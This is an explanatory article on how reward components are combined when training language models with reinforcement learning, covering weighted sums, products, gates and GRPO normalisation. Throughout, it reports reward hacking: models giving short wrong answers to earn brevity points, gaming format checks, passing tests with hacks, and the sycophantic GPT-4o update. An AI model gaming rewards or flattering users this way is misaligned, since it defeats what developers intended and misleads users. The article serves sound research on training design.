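# Adding or multiplying rewards when training language models, and whether hard gates prevent reward hacking

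## Training a language model on several rewards at once

Reinforcement learning trains a system on scores instead of worked examples. A language model writes responses to a prompt, a grader gives each response a score called the reward, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually apply this step last, after training the model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous corpus and fine-tuning it on answers that people or other models wrote. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's account of an update that went wrong, describes this pattern in the training of ChatGPT.

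A language model normally receives its reward as a single number at the end of each response. A developer who wants answers that are right, short and readable therefore computes several scores, called the components of the reward, and needs a rule for combining them. The obvious rule is to add them up with weights. Another is to multiply them, so that a zero on any component makes the whole reward zero. Intermediate rules withhold reward only when some chosen condition fails. The choice matters because a model can sometimes collect reward for brevity or good style while getting the answer wrong.

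### Where the scores come from

Some reward components are computed by ordinary programs. In *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), a report on a reasoning model, the model had to put its final answer to a mathematics problem in a fixed place, such as a box, so that a program could compare it with the known answer. For competition programming, a compiler ran the model's code against test cases. Such checks are precise on the tasks they fit. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out that they are brittle outside those tasks, where a model can exploit loopholes in the format, the length or the test cases to pass the check without solving the task.

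Helpfulness can't be checked against an answer key, so developers train a second network, called a reward model, to score it. People or another model compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to score the preferred response higher. DeepSeek-AI trained its helpfulness model on 66,000 such pairs. An earlier DeepSeek model judged each pair four times, with the order of the responses shuffled, and the company kept only pairs with a clear margin. It trained a separate safety model on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled safe or unsafe. DeepSeek-AI did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks, because it had seen language models exploit them during large-scale training.

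The remaining common source of rewards is a judge, a language model that grades the response directly. Often it marks each criterion in a rubric, a written checklist, so a rubric of ten criteria can yield ten reward components. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists the known weaknesses of judges: they favour long answers, the position of an answer can sway them, and they are unreliable on complicated factual questions.

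### Why one score is rarely enough

DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, on only two rewards, one for a correct result and one for keeping its reasoning inside designated tags, and added them with equal weight. The model became very good at mathematics, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, since neither reward discouraged these problems. For R1, the company added another reward, the share of words in the reasoning that belong to the target language. DeepSeek-AI accepted a slight loss of performance in exchange for more readable text.

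An auxiliary reward is a component that serves something other than the main goal, most often length or format. Kimi k1.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was trained with a length reward that had its own weight, and Alibaba combined answer checkers with learned reward models to train QwQ. Shen and colleagues describe such mixtures as normal for general-purpose models, and Yang and colleagues find that developers typically fall back on fixed weighted sums to balance conflicting goals.

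Yang and colleagues observe that every extra reward component gives the model one more thing to exploit, so a sparse reward is harder to exploit. OpenAI had a related problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, with several changes at once, including a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after its stated release date. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. This assessment did not come from a controlled test, but the new signal, which OpenAI called "often useful", still seems to have done harm in combination with the other changes.

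This kind of failure is called reward hacking, which means raising the training reward while doing worse at what the developer meant the reward to measure. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, for example, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on mathematics problems with one point for a correct answer and one for a response under 200 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Asked for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21, a copy trained on correctness alone worked through the problem in 205 tokens and reached the right answer, 4. The copy trained on the sum of the two scores wrote only eight tokens and answered 1, which earned the point for brevity but not the one for correctness.

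Li and colleagues use a formal definition of hackability. A training reward R and a true reward R\*, which is what the developer actually wants, form a hackable pair if one possible model earns more R on average than another but less R\*. When R has several components, the pair can be hackable even if nothing is wrong with any of them. In the example, the problem comes from adding the rewards, since a short answer is a reasonable thing to want and short correct answers to these problems exist.

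### From reward to update

A reward changes nothing until a training algorithm turns it into an update. Most of the experiments on combining rewards use Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Earlier practice relied on a second network, roughly as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward to expect at each point. GRPO drops that network. It samples a group of responses to one prompt, scores them all, and compares them with each other:

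advantage of response *i* = (reward of response *i* − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training raises the probability of a response with a positive advantage and lowers that of a response with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Every token in a response gets the same advantage. Shao and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question, and DeepSeek-AI later sampled 16 for R1.

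In a group of four responses with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √0.1875, about 0.433. The successful response gets an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433, or about +1.73, and each of the others gets about −0.58.

The advantages don't depend on the scale of the rewards. If the successful response had earned 0.1 instead of 1, the advantages would be the same. If all four responses earn the same reward, whether 0 or 1, the formula's numerator and denominator are both zero. Implementations then set the advantage to zero or skip the group, so the model learns nothing from that prompt.

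### The rules for combining scores

Let *c* be the correctness score, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let *s* be a style score between 0 and 1. The same rules extend to more than two scores.

A **weighted sum**, or additive reward, is w₁c + w₂s, where the developer fixes the weights in advance. It allows compensation, meaning that a high score on one component can make up for failure on another. A typical small example is the reward function in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025), which gives 1.0 for a correct answer and adds 0.1 for good formatting. A wrong answer in the right format therefore still earns 0.1.

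A **product**, or multiplicative reward, is c × s. Any zero makes the total zero.

The **minimum**, min(c, s), sets the reward to the lowest component score. It equals the product when either score is exactly 0 or 1, as *c* always is here. Otherwise the minimum is higher. For example, scores of 0.6 and 0.5 give a minimum of 0.5 and a product of 0.3. There is some evidence for a related rule. Yang and colleagues cite work in which Cheng and colleagues substantially reduced hacking by using the minimum of the scores for successive reasoning steps instead of their sum, though that rule combined steps, not separate goals.

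A **strict AND** gives a reward of 1 if every component is satisfied and 0 otherwise. If the scores are graded, it needs a threshold for counting a component as satisfied. If every component is 0 or 1, the product, the minimum and the strict AND are the same rule, and Li and colleagues implement their AND as a minimum. All of these rules reward joint success, meaning that a single response satisfies every component.

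A **gate** is a pass/fail factor that withholds all or part of the reward when a condition fails. A **veto** is a gate that sets the whole reward to zero when a response has a listed fault. For example, ThinkPrune, Yang and colleagues' method for shortening a model's reasoning, gives zero reward to any response over a token limit, which the developers lower from round to round. A veto doesn't change the reward for any other response, so its effect depends on which faults are listed.

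A **correctness gate** rewards correct answers and gives credit for other components only when the answer is correct. Li and colleagues test c(1 + s)/2, where c is the correctness score and s is the style score. This is the λ = 1 case of their general formula c(1 + λs)/(1 + λ), in which λ sets the weight of style for a correct answer. Shen and colleagues' LASER method works on the same principle, giving a bonus for staying within a target length only to correct responses.

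Two extreme answers show how the rules differ. One is correct with no style (c = 1, s = 0), and the other is wrong with perfect style (c = 0, s = 1). An equal-weight sum gives each answer 0.5, and the product gives each 0. The correctness gate gives the correct answer 0.5 and the wrong one 0, which is possible because it treats correctness and style differently.

### Four answers under each rule

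As an example, consider four answers to one question. Answer A is correct but badly written, with a style score of 0.2. Answer B is wrong but beautifully written, with a style score of 1.0. Answer C is correct and well written, with a style score of 0.9. Answer D is wrong and badly written. The strict AND below treats a score of at least 0.5 as a pass. The veto applies to an equal-weight sum, and its only listed fault is a wrong answer.

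| Rule | Formula | A (1, 0.2) | B (0, 1.0) | C (1, 0.9) | D (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | 0.5c + 0.5s | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Sum that favours style | 0.3c + 0.7s | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0 |
| Product | c × s | 0.20 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Minimum | min(c, s) | 0.20 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Strict AND | 1 if c ≥ 0.5 and s ≥ 0.5, else 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Veto on wrong answers | 0 if c = 0, else 0.5c + 0.5s | 0.60 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
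| Correctness gate | c(1 + s)/2 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |

Every rule ranks C first, but the rules disagree about A and B. A weighted sum with equal weights gives B, the wrong answer, 0.5, only 0.1 less than A, the plain correct one. B moves ahead when style carries more than five ninths of the total weight, as it does with weights of 0.3 for correctness and 0.7 for style. The product and the minimum give B zero, but they also cut A to 0.2, and the strict AND scores A no higher than D. The veto and the correctness gate agree in every column only because the veto's list includes B's fault. If the list named only excessive length, B would keep its 0.5 as long as it was short.

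Suppose now that the four answers form one GRPO group. The rewards above turn into these advantages:

| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | +0.26 | −0.04 | +1.29 | −1.51 |
| Sum that favours style | −0.22 | +0.53 | +1.19 | −1.50 |
| Product or minimum | −0.20 | −0.74 | +1.69 | −0.74 |
| Strict AND | −0.58 | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Veto or correctness gate | +0.52 | −0.95 | +1.38 | −0.95 |

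The sum that favours style pushes the model towards a wrong answer and away from a right one. The product also pushes the model away from a correct answer, A, because A's reward of 0.2, though positive, is below the group's mean of 0.275. A's advantage depends heavily on the other answers in the group. If a second copy of D replaces C, A becomes the only answer with a positive reward under the product, and its advantage rises to +1.73, the same as if it had earned full marks. Under the strict AND, all four answers in that group get zero, so no update follows.

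So evaluating a rule for combining rewards means asking which responses it ranks above others and whether training follows that ranking. Training may not follow it, because the model learns only from comparisons among the responses it happens to produce.

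## How a weighted sum pays for wrong answers

With a weighted-sum reward w₁c + w₂s, where c is the correctness score and s is the style score, raising s from 0 to 1 adds w₂ whether the answer is right or wrong. A model's average reward is therefore w₁ times its share of correct answers plus w₂ times its average style score, regardless of which answers are well written. Suppose two models each get half their answers right and write half their answers well. If the first writes its correct answers well and the second its wrong ones, they earn the same average reward, although the second never produces an answer that is both right and well written.

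A weighted sum can favour guessing even when correctness has the larger weight and every correct answer outscores every wrong one, because training favours the way of answering with the higher average reward. Suppose the reward is w₁ for a correct answer plus w₂ for a short one, and the model can either work a problem out or guess. Working it out gives the right answer 30% of the time and stays under the length limit 20% of the time. Guessing is right 5% of the time and always short. Working it out has the higher average reward only if 0.25w₁ is greater than 0.80w₂, so correctness needs more than 3.2 times the weight of brevity. On a harder problem, where working it out succeeds 2% of the time and guessing 1%, correctness needs more than 80 times the weight if the chances of staying under the length limit are the same. The developer has to choose one pair of weights for both problems.

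### Why the easiest component comes first

A simple model shows how a component's difficulty affects how fast it improves. Suppose the language model's success rate on a component is p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ, the log-odds of success, is a single adjustable number. A component with weight w adds wp to the average reward, and the slope of wp with respect to θ is wp(1 − p). A correctness component with weight 1 and a success rate of 1% has a slope of about 0.01. A format component with weight 0.1 and a success rate of 40% has a slope of 0.024, so the first updates improve format more than twice as fast as correctness.

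GRPO learns only from reward differences within a group of responses. If 1% of answers are right and 40% of responses are correctly formatted, about 8% of groups of eight contain both right and wrong answers, while 98% contain both formatted and unformatted responses.

This problem goes away once format succeeds 99% of the time, because the slope for format falls to about 0.001 and correctness dominates the update. The model therefore learns an easy component that is compatible with a correct answer early, and after that the component has little effect on training. A component that conflicts with correctness does more harm, because the model can earn its reward by giving up on the task.

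In the NVIDIA paper *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) show this competition in training. They gave DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, a small reasoning model, one point for a correct mathematics answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. The length score was nearly perfect after about 100 of the 500 training steps. Correctness dropped over the same period and then recovered, but under ordinary GRPO it began to fall again after about 400 steps.

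A weighted sum can also let a passed correctness check make up for a failure elsewhere. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) combines the correctness check with a second score from a discriminator, a network trained to tell the model's solutions from human ones. On a coding task called countdown, the model easily learned hacks that passed the correctness check, and the discriminator easily spotted them. When the two scores were added, a hacked solution still earned the points for passing. Multiplying them reduced the reward to zero once the discriminator caught the hack, which changed the results substantially. On a bug-fixing task, the choice made little difference.

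### Why a smaller weight may not help under GRPO

If a format bonus does harm, the natural response is to shrink it. GRPO can undo the change. Take a group of *n* responses, none of them correct, of which *m* earn a format bonus *b* and the rest earn nothing:

mean reward = *mb*/*n*

standard deviation = *b*√(*m*(*n* − *m*))/*n*

advantage of a formatted response = (*b* − *mb*/*n*) ÷ (*b*√(*m*(*n* − *m*))/*n*) = √((*n* − *m*)/*m*)

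The bonus *b* cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the advantage. If two of eight responses are formatted, each of those two gets an advantage of √(6/2), about +1.73, and each of the other six gets −√(2/6), about −0.58, whether the bonus is 0.1 or 0.5. Two correct answers worth a full point each would also get +1.73 if the other six responses scored zero. So when every answer in a group is wrong, GRPO reinforces good formatting as strongly as it would reinforce solving the problem.

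Small differences between implementations don't restore the weight's effect. Some use the sample standard deviation, which divides by *n* − 1 and lowers 1.73 to about 1.62. They also add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports code with the sample version and a constant of one millionth, so the size of the bonus would start to matter only when the bonus was down to millionths of a point.

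The weight does matter when a group contains both right and wrong answers. The table below gives the advantages when a correct answer earns 1 and good formatting adds a bonus.

| Group of eight | Response | Bonus 0.1 | Bonus 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None correct, two formatted | Wrong, formatted | +1.73 | +1.73 |
| | Wrong, unformatted | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| One correct but unformatted, two wrong but formatted | Correct, unformatted | +2.62 | +2.12 |
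| | Wrong, formatted | −0.15 | +0.71 |
| | Wrong, unformatted | −0.46 | −0.71 |
| All correct, two formatted | Correct, formatted | +1.73 | +1.73 |
| | Correct, unformatted | −0.58 | −0.58 |

In the middle group, a formatted wrong answer gets a positive advantage only if the bonus is larger than 1/6. With *k* correct but unformatted answers, the threshold is *k*/(*n* − *m*), so each extra correct answer makes a given bonus safer. When all eight answers are correct, the weight cancels again because the rewards take only two values. This is less worrying, since the update favours one correct answer over another.

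The weight cancels more often on harder questions. If 5% of the model's answers to a question are right, a group of eight has no right answer 66% of the time. At 20%, the figure is 17%. A low weight therefore has the least effect on the questions where the model is most likely to guess. Li and colleagues found that lowering the weight delayed the loss of correctness but did not reliably prevent it.

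When every response in a group is wrong, a reward that sums correctness and format depends on format alone. A small open experiment used a format-only reward to train Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion parameters, on 100 school word problems from GSM8K. The experimenter asked the model to put its final answer between tags, and the reward checked only the tags. Over 100 steps, the share of responses with correct tags rose from 0.438 to 1.000. Accuracy, measured by the last number in the response, fell from 0.228 to 0.060 in the first 20 steps and to 0.025 by step 100.

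The same experimenter also trained on a sum, with 0.7 for accuracy and 0.3 for format, expecting format to crowd out accuracy. Instead, format rose from 0.390 to 0.838 and last-number accuracy from 0.258 to 0.325, almost the same accuracy as a run rewarded for accuracy alone (0.335). Most of the gain in average reward still came from format, whose rise of 0.448, at a weight of 0.3, accounts for about 0.134 of the 0.189 increase. One reason the sum did no harm may be that the problems were easy enough for the model. The more lenient accuracy check used for the reward passed about 38% of responses before training. At that rate, if all problems were equally hard, only about 2% of groups would have no passing answer. Each run used one random seed and 50 evaluation problems, so small differences between runs mean little.

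Wang (2026) ran a much larger test of the cancellation in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*. Wang trained Qwen3 models as agents in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, with 10 points for completing a task and 0 for failing. At each step, the agents also earned an extra reward for improving their prediction of what they would observe next, multiplied by a coefficient λ. These extra rewards could total at most λ per attempt, and λ was normally 0.1, a hundredth of the reward for success.

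The agents settled into situations where nothing unexpected happened, so they learned to predict almost perfectly but completed almost no tasks. Wang then tried three values of λ covering a tenfold range. The largest advantages stayed between about ±7 and ±9 with no trend, and the agents finished with success rates of 1%, 0% and 1%. When he removed only the division by the standard deviation, performance returned to that of agents trained without the prediction reward. Wang notes that λ cancels out only while the prediction reward supplies most of the variation within a group. The reward also included a penalty for invalid actions, and if the penalty's variation dominates, the advantage depends on the penalty instead.

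Scaling by the standard deviation distorts other kinds of reward too. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) studies recommendation models rewarded by the share of human responders who named the recommended item. If one response in a group hits an item and the others hit nothing, it gets the same advantage whether one of 40 people named the item or all 40 did. Training diverged in one run but was stable on another model with an added control on length, and the paper treats the distortion as a worst case. *Learning When to Think* (2026) found the same problem with a reward that shrinks slightly with each token of reasoning. When every response in a group was correct, tiny differences in length became full-sized advantages, which diverted training from harder problems. That reward multiplies correctness by a length factor, so replacing a sum with a product doesn't remove the problem.

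The obvious fix is to drop the division and subtract only the mean, as a variant called Dr.GRPO does. In the all-wrong group with two formatted responses, a bonus of 0.1 then gives them an advantage of +0.075 and a bonus of 0.5 gives +0.375, so the weight affects the advantage again. The evidence for this fix is mixed. It worked for Wang's agents, and *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that it improved quality and diversity when the reward was a noisy score from a learned model, but made little difference when the reward was sparse and free of noise. In a tool-calling experiment by Liu and colleagues, however, where the model had to call external programs in a prescribed format, format compliance was 0% without the division and 76% under ordinary GRPO. The correctness score there ran from −3 to 3 and the format score from 0 to 1, so correctness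 may have outweighed format.

Dropping the division also doesn't change the sign of the advantage, so a formatted wrong answer still gets a positive advantage in a group where every answer is wrong. When Li and colleagues used Dr.GRPO in their test on short math answers, the sum still collapsed.

### A correct answer with a negative advantage

A right answer can also get a negative advantage, as answer A did in the earlier worked example. In *GDEPO*, Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) prove that this must happen under a certain condition. They train models to write mathematical proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check proofs, so a correct answer here is a proof the program has accepted.

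Let α be the weight of correctness, *p* the share of correct responses in the group, and *r*₁ and *r*₀ the average auxiliary reward of the correct and the wrong responses. The correct responses earn α + *r*₁ on average. The group mean is *p*(α + *r*₁) + (1 − *p*)*r*₀. Subtracting the second from the first gives

(1 − *p*)(α + *r*₁ − *r*₀)

which is negative if *r*₀ − *r*₁ is greater than α. In that case the correct responses average less than the group as a whole. At least one of them must then lie below the group mean, and its advantage is negative.

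Yan and colleagues also claim the converse, that a correct response can get a negative advantage only if the correct responses average less than the group. That step of the proof fails. Answer A is a counterexample, because under the sum that favoured style the two correct answers averaged 0.685 and the whole group only about 0.518. The other correct answer pulled the average up. For a single correct response with auxiliary reward *a*, the exact condition for a negative advantage is

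*a* < (group mean of auxiliary rewards) − (1 − *p*)α

A correct response has a positive advantage as long as its auxiliary reward is less than (1 − *p*)α below the group average. This margin shrinks as more of the group gets the answer right, from ⅞α when one response in eight is correct to ⅛α when seven are.

Yan and colleagues' proof assumes that correctness and the auxiliary rewards are independent, so *r*₀ − *r*₁ is zero on average and their sufficient condition holds only by chance in a small group. Rewarding brevity is riskier than the proof suggests, because wrong answers to hard problems are often shorter than right ones, which makes this difference systematic.

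Yan and colleagues trained Goedel-Prover-V2, an 8-billion-parameter prover, on an equally weighted sum of rewards for correctness, low repetition and short length. Compared with training on correctness alone, this cut the average length on the MiniF2F benchmark from about 9,640 tokens to 7,900, but the pass rate fell from 84.8% to 83.2%. On PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems, the number solved fell from 27 to 24.

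Their remedy, the equal-right advantage, lets correctness set the sign of the advantage while the other rewards set only its size. It applies when the share of correct responses to a question is below a threshold. Above that, the method returns to ordinary GRPO. The prover trained this way reached 85.3% on MiniF2F and solved 31 PutnamBench problems, and its MiniF2F outputs were about 630 tokens shorter than after training on correctness alone. The results are averages of ten runs, but the two methods used training sets with different shares of hard problems, each chosen to suit its method best. The drop of 1.6 points on MiniF2F is also only about four of its 244 problems.

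### Scaling each component separately

Another response to these failures is to standardise the components before adding them. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, start from the observation that the component with the most variation dominates an ordinary GRPO advantage. For uncorrelated components, the correlation between one component and the advantage is that component's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. With standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total's is √26, so the correlations are about 0.20 and 0.98, and training almost ignores the first component. MO-GRPO computes a separate advantage for each:

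advantage of response *i* = Σₖ (score of *i* on component *k* − group mean of *k*) ÷ group standard deviation of *k*

With *K* uncorrelated components, each now has a correlation of 1/√*K* with the advantage, or about 0.71 when there are two. The theorem assumes infinitely large groups, but the method also worked in experiments with groups of two to six.

The main test was translation with two rewards, one for accuracy and one for readability. When the target language was Japanese, a Llama model trained with GRPO on the sum learned to return English text, which scored 0.99 for readability. On the English-to-Chinese task, 14.7% of the untrained model's outputs were not in Chinese. GRPO raised that share to 68.7%, while MO-GRPO lowered it to 5.6%. An independent judge, GPT-4o-mini, preferred MO-GRPO's translations to the untrained model's 71.7% of the time, compared with 33.2% for GRPO's. But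 a heavy penalty for output in the wrong language also fixed most of the problem. It cut GRPO's share of non-Chinese outputs to 1.2% and raised its win rate to 71.5%, compared with 74.0% for MO-GRPO with the same penalty. Repairing the faulty readability score mattered more than the choice of normalisation.

GDPO uses the same per-component scaling and then standardises the summed advantages across the whole training batch. It is meant to preserve information that is lost when total rewards are standardised within a group. In a group of two responses with two pass/fail components, total rewards of 0 and 1 give advantages of −0.71 and +0.71, and so do totals of 0 and 2, even though one response in the second group satisfied both components. Under GDPO, the second pair becomes −1.41 and +1.41 before the batch step. In the tool-calling experiment, averaged over five runs, Qwen2.5-1.5B reached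 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct format with GDPO, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO.

Neither method ranks the components. In a group of eight with six long correct answers, one short wrong answer and one long wrong answer, an equal-weight sum of correctness and brevity gives the short wrong answer the same reward as each long correct one. When the components are scaled separately, correctness contributes +0.58 to a correct answer and −1.73 to a wrong one, and brevity contributes +2.65 to the only short answer and −0.38 to the others. The totals are +0.91 for the short wrong answer and +0.20 for each long correct one. Scaling breaks the tie in favour of the wrong answer because brevity is rarer than correctness in this group and so earns a larger advantage.

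Scaling can also override a weight that the developer chose. In the middle group of the table above, a formatted wrong answer gets an advantage of −0.15 under GRPO with a bonus of 0.1. With separate scaling and equal coefficients, it gets +1.35. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal weighting is a problem when priorities differ, as with safety and style. GDPO lets the developer apply weights after scaling, which keeps the weights from cancelling in all-wrong groups, but a formatted wrong answer in those groups still gets a positive advantage. Li and colleagues, who used MO-GRPO without such weights, saw correctness collapse much as it did under an ordinary sum.

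Liu and colleagues' mathematics results fit this reading. On AIME, a hard competition benchmark, GDPO gave higher accuracy than GRPO for all three models they trained with the length reward. But even with GDPO, all three were less accurate than before training.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
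| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |

In exchange, the models became much more concise. Under GDPO, the share of the 7B model's AIME responses over the length limit fell from 85.6% to 0.2%. That tradeoff may suit some uses, but it doesn't suit a developer who puts accuracy first.

Liu and colleagues then tried to express that priority with weights, lowering the length weight from 1.0 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 for the 7B model. The first two reductions barely changed how often responses exceeded the limit, and the share clearly rose on AIME only at 0.25. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. With GDPO, AIME accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model, while 12.3% of responses exceeded the limit. GRPO with the same change reached 53.3%, with 29.2% over the limit. The new reward is c + cℓ, or c(1 + ℓ), where ℓ is the length score. Apart from a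 constant factor, this is the correctness gate from the previous section, so the priority came from the gate, and GDPO's separate scaling improved on it.

### The case for adding

The first advantage of a sum is that it still gives a signal when no answer is fully right. A strict gate on correctness returns zero for every response in an all-wrong group, so the model learns nothing from that group. At a 1% success rate, about 92% of groups of eight responses are all wrong. *What Broke & Why* (2026), which recommends gating behavioural rewards behind correctness, warns of this problem. Its gate worked because the correctness score was F1, which gives partial credit for partly matching the reference answer, so many responses scored above zero. For tasks where the correctness score is near zero on almost every attempt, it advises adding partial credit, fine-tuning the model on worked examples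 first, or starting with easier problems.

Whether the extra signal from a sum is useful depends on what it rewards. A point for each test a program passes moves the model towards a program that passes them all, but a point for brevity moves it away from a long solution it hasn't yet found. An early format bonus doesn't reward progress towards a correct answer, but it may help the model start earning the main reward. If the checker reads only answers inside a box, a model that never uses the box can't earn anything for correctness.

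Sums are also easy to tune, because the weights set an exchange rate between components that a developer can change gradually. A model that maximises a sum with positive weights is efficient, meaning that no other model scores better on one component without scoring worse on another. Any model that did would have a higher sum. When goals can be traded against each other, as when DeepSeek-AI accepted slightly worse performance for more readable reasoning, a sum describes the choice well. But efficiency doesn't depend on which component matters most, so a model that always gives a short wrong answer can be efficient if no model answers as briefly and gets more right.

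The strongest guarantee for an added reward comes from Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, who proved in 1999 that one family of bonuses leaves the best policy unchanged, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. The developer assigns every state of the task a number Φ, called its potential, which might be the share of a proof's subgoals already complete. Moving from state *x* to state *y* earns an extra reward of γΦ(*y*) − Φ(*x*), where γ is the discount applied to later rewards. Over a whole episode the intermediate terms cancel:

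(γΦ(x₁) − Φ(x₀)) + γ(γΦ(x₂) − Φ(x₁)) + … = γᵀΦ(x_T) − Φ(x₀)

If the final state has a potential of zero, the bonuses add up to −Φ(x₀), which depends only on where the episode began. Every policy gets the same total, so the bonus can't change which one is best, though it can speed up learning by rewarding progress along the way.

A style or length bonus on a finished answer depends on the response and doesn't cancel, so it isn't potential-based. If a developer treats the whole response as a single step, the only possible potential-based bonus is a constant for each prompt, which GRPO subtracts anyway. A reward can also look like shaping without being safe. Wang's prediction reward was a difference between successive scores, but the scores rated the agent's own predictions, so the potential changed with the policy and the theorem didn't apply. GRPO also standardised the rewards separately at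 each step, before the terms could cancel, and the bound of λ on the total didn't limit the size of the updates.

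## The product as a measure of joint success

If each component scores 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, their product is 1 only when a response passes all of them. The average product over many responses is therefore the share that pass everything. This requires no statistical assumptions, such as independence between the components.

Some benchmarks already score models with a product. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, gave language models prompts with up to ten instructions, such as length limits and required keywords. They multiplied the pass-or-fail scores on each prompt and averaged the products to get the share of prompts on which a model followed every instruction. They also reported the plain average of the scores, which is what an equal-weight sum would reward.

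These two measures differ because a sum ignores which successes occur together. For a correctness score *c* and a style score *s*,

E[cs] = E[c]E[s] + Cov(c, s)

where E is the average over responses, and Cov, the covariance, is positive when the two scores tend to be high on the same responses. For the two models in the previous section that each get half their answers right and write half their answers well, E[c]E[s] is 0.25. The covariance is +0.25 for the model that writes its correct answers well, which brings joint success to 0.5, and −0.25 for the other, which brings it to 0.

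The gap between the two measures grows with the number of components. Suppose a model meets each of ten criteria 90% of the time. An equal-weight sum gives it an average reward of 0.90. If the ten successes are independent, it meets all ten criteria on 0.9¹⁰ of its responses, or about 35%. If they aren't, the share can range from 0, when every response fails exactly one criterion, to 90%, when all the failures fall on the same tenth of the responses. A developer therefore can't tell from an average of 0.90 whether the model ever produces a fully satisfactory response.

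Multiplying success rates measured on different responses doesn't solve this problem. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proves a version of this point for repeated attempts at a two-part problem. If a model has an independent 50% chance of solving each part on each attempt, then over two attempts it has a 75% chance of solving any given part at least once. The product for the two parts is 56%, but the chance that at least one attempt solves both is 44%, because the two successes may come from different attempts. A reward for joint success has to multiply the scores within each response before averaging across responses.

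### How far real criteria are from independent

Harada and colleagues tested whether separate success rates predict joint success. They first measured how often each model followed each instruction on its own, then multiplied those rates. For prompts with ten instructions, the prediction was off by 0.34 on average across six models, on a scale from 0 to 1. When they measured each rate with the other nine instructions present, the error fell to 0.02. So the failures were close to independent, but each instruction was harder to follow alongside others. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to a limit on the length of each line of code 97% of the time when that was the only instruction, but 2% of the time when the prompt included five other style rules.

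Harada and colleagues screened out conflicting instructions, but Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, kept them. They measured the interaction between each of 231 pairs of instructions as the rate of following both minus the product of the separate rates. For pass/fail scores with the same underlying rates, this is the covariance in the formula above. Fifteen pairs were logically impossible to satisfy, such as a limit of 50 words alongside a minimum of 150. Some of the remaining pairs were still followed together far less often than independence predicts. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never combined exactly five bullet points with a section on assumptions, although the two are compatible. Anand and Chattaraj put the share of such pairs at about 12%, just above the top of their confidence interval of 4.6% to 11.6%, so the exact figure is uncertain. Other pairs were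 followed together more often than independence predicts, especially those that included a request to cite named sources.

Assuming independence therefore gives a rough idea of how quickly joint success falls as instructions are added. On *SWE-IF* (2025), a coding benchmark, most advanced models satisfied all their instructions less than half the time once there were three or more. A model that independently follows each instruction 79% of the time would satisfy three instructions together about 49% of the time.

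### What a graded score has to mean

Many scores fall between 0 and 1, as when a judge gives an answer's style 0.6 or a program passes 60% of its tests. The product of two such scores estimates the probability that a response is good on both components only if two conditions hold. First, each score must be calibrated, so that 60% of the responses scored 0.6 on style have good style. Second, once a response's scores are known, learning that it is good on one component must not change the probability that it is good on the other.

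Small calibration errors matter more as the number of criteria grows. If a judge reports 0.95 on each of ten independent criteria when the true chance is 0.90, the product is 0.60, but the true chance of passing all ten is 0.35. Duplicate criteria make the product too low. If two criteria check the same thing and a response has a 0.8 chance of passing, the product is 0.64, but the chance of passing both is 0.8.

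In *Combining Independent Modules to Solve Multiple-choice Synonym and Analogy Problems*, Turney, Bigham and colleagues state the same conditions for combining several programs' guesses about one multiple-choice question. They derive a product rule from Bayes' theorem by assuming that each program is calibrated and that the programs are independent given the correct answer. They note that two programs with identical outputs break the second assumption, because multiplying counts the same evidence twice. On their synonym questions, the product rule was no more accurate than a weighted sum (80.0% versus 80.2%), though it gave the correct answers higher probabilities.

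A style score often measures degree rather than probability. The product is then only a rule for ranking responses, and the argument from joint success doesn't support it. It has to be justified by the incentives it creates.

When correctness is pass/fail and style is graded, the average product has a simple meaning, whatever the style score stands for:

E[cs] = (share of answers that are correct) × (average style of the correct answers)

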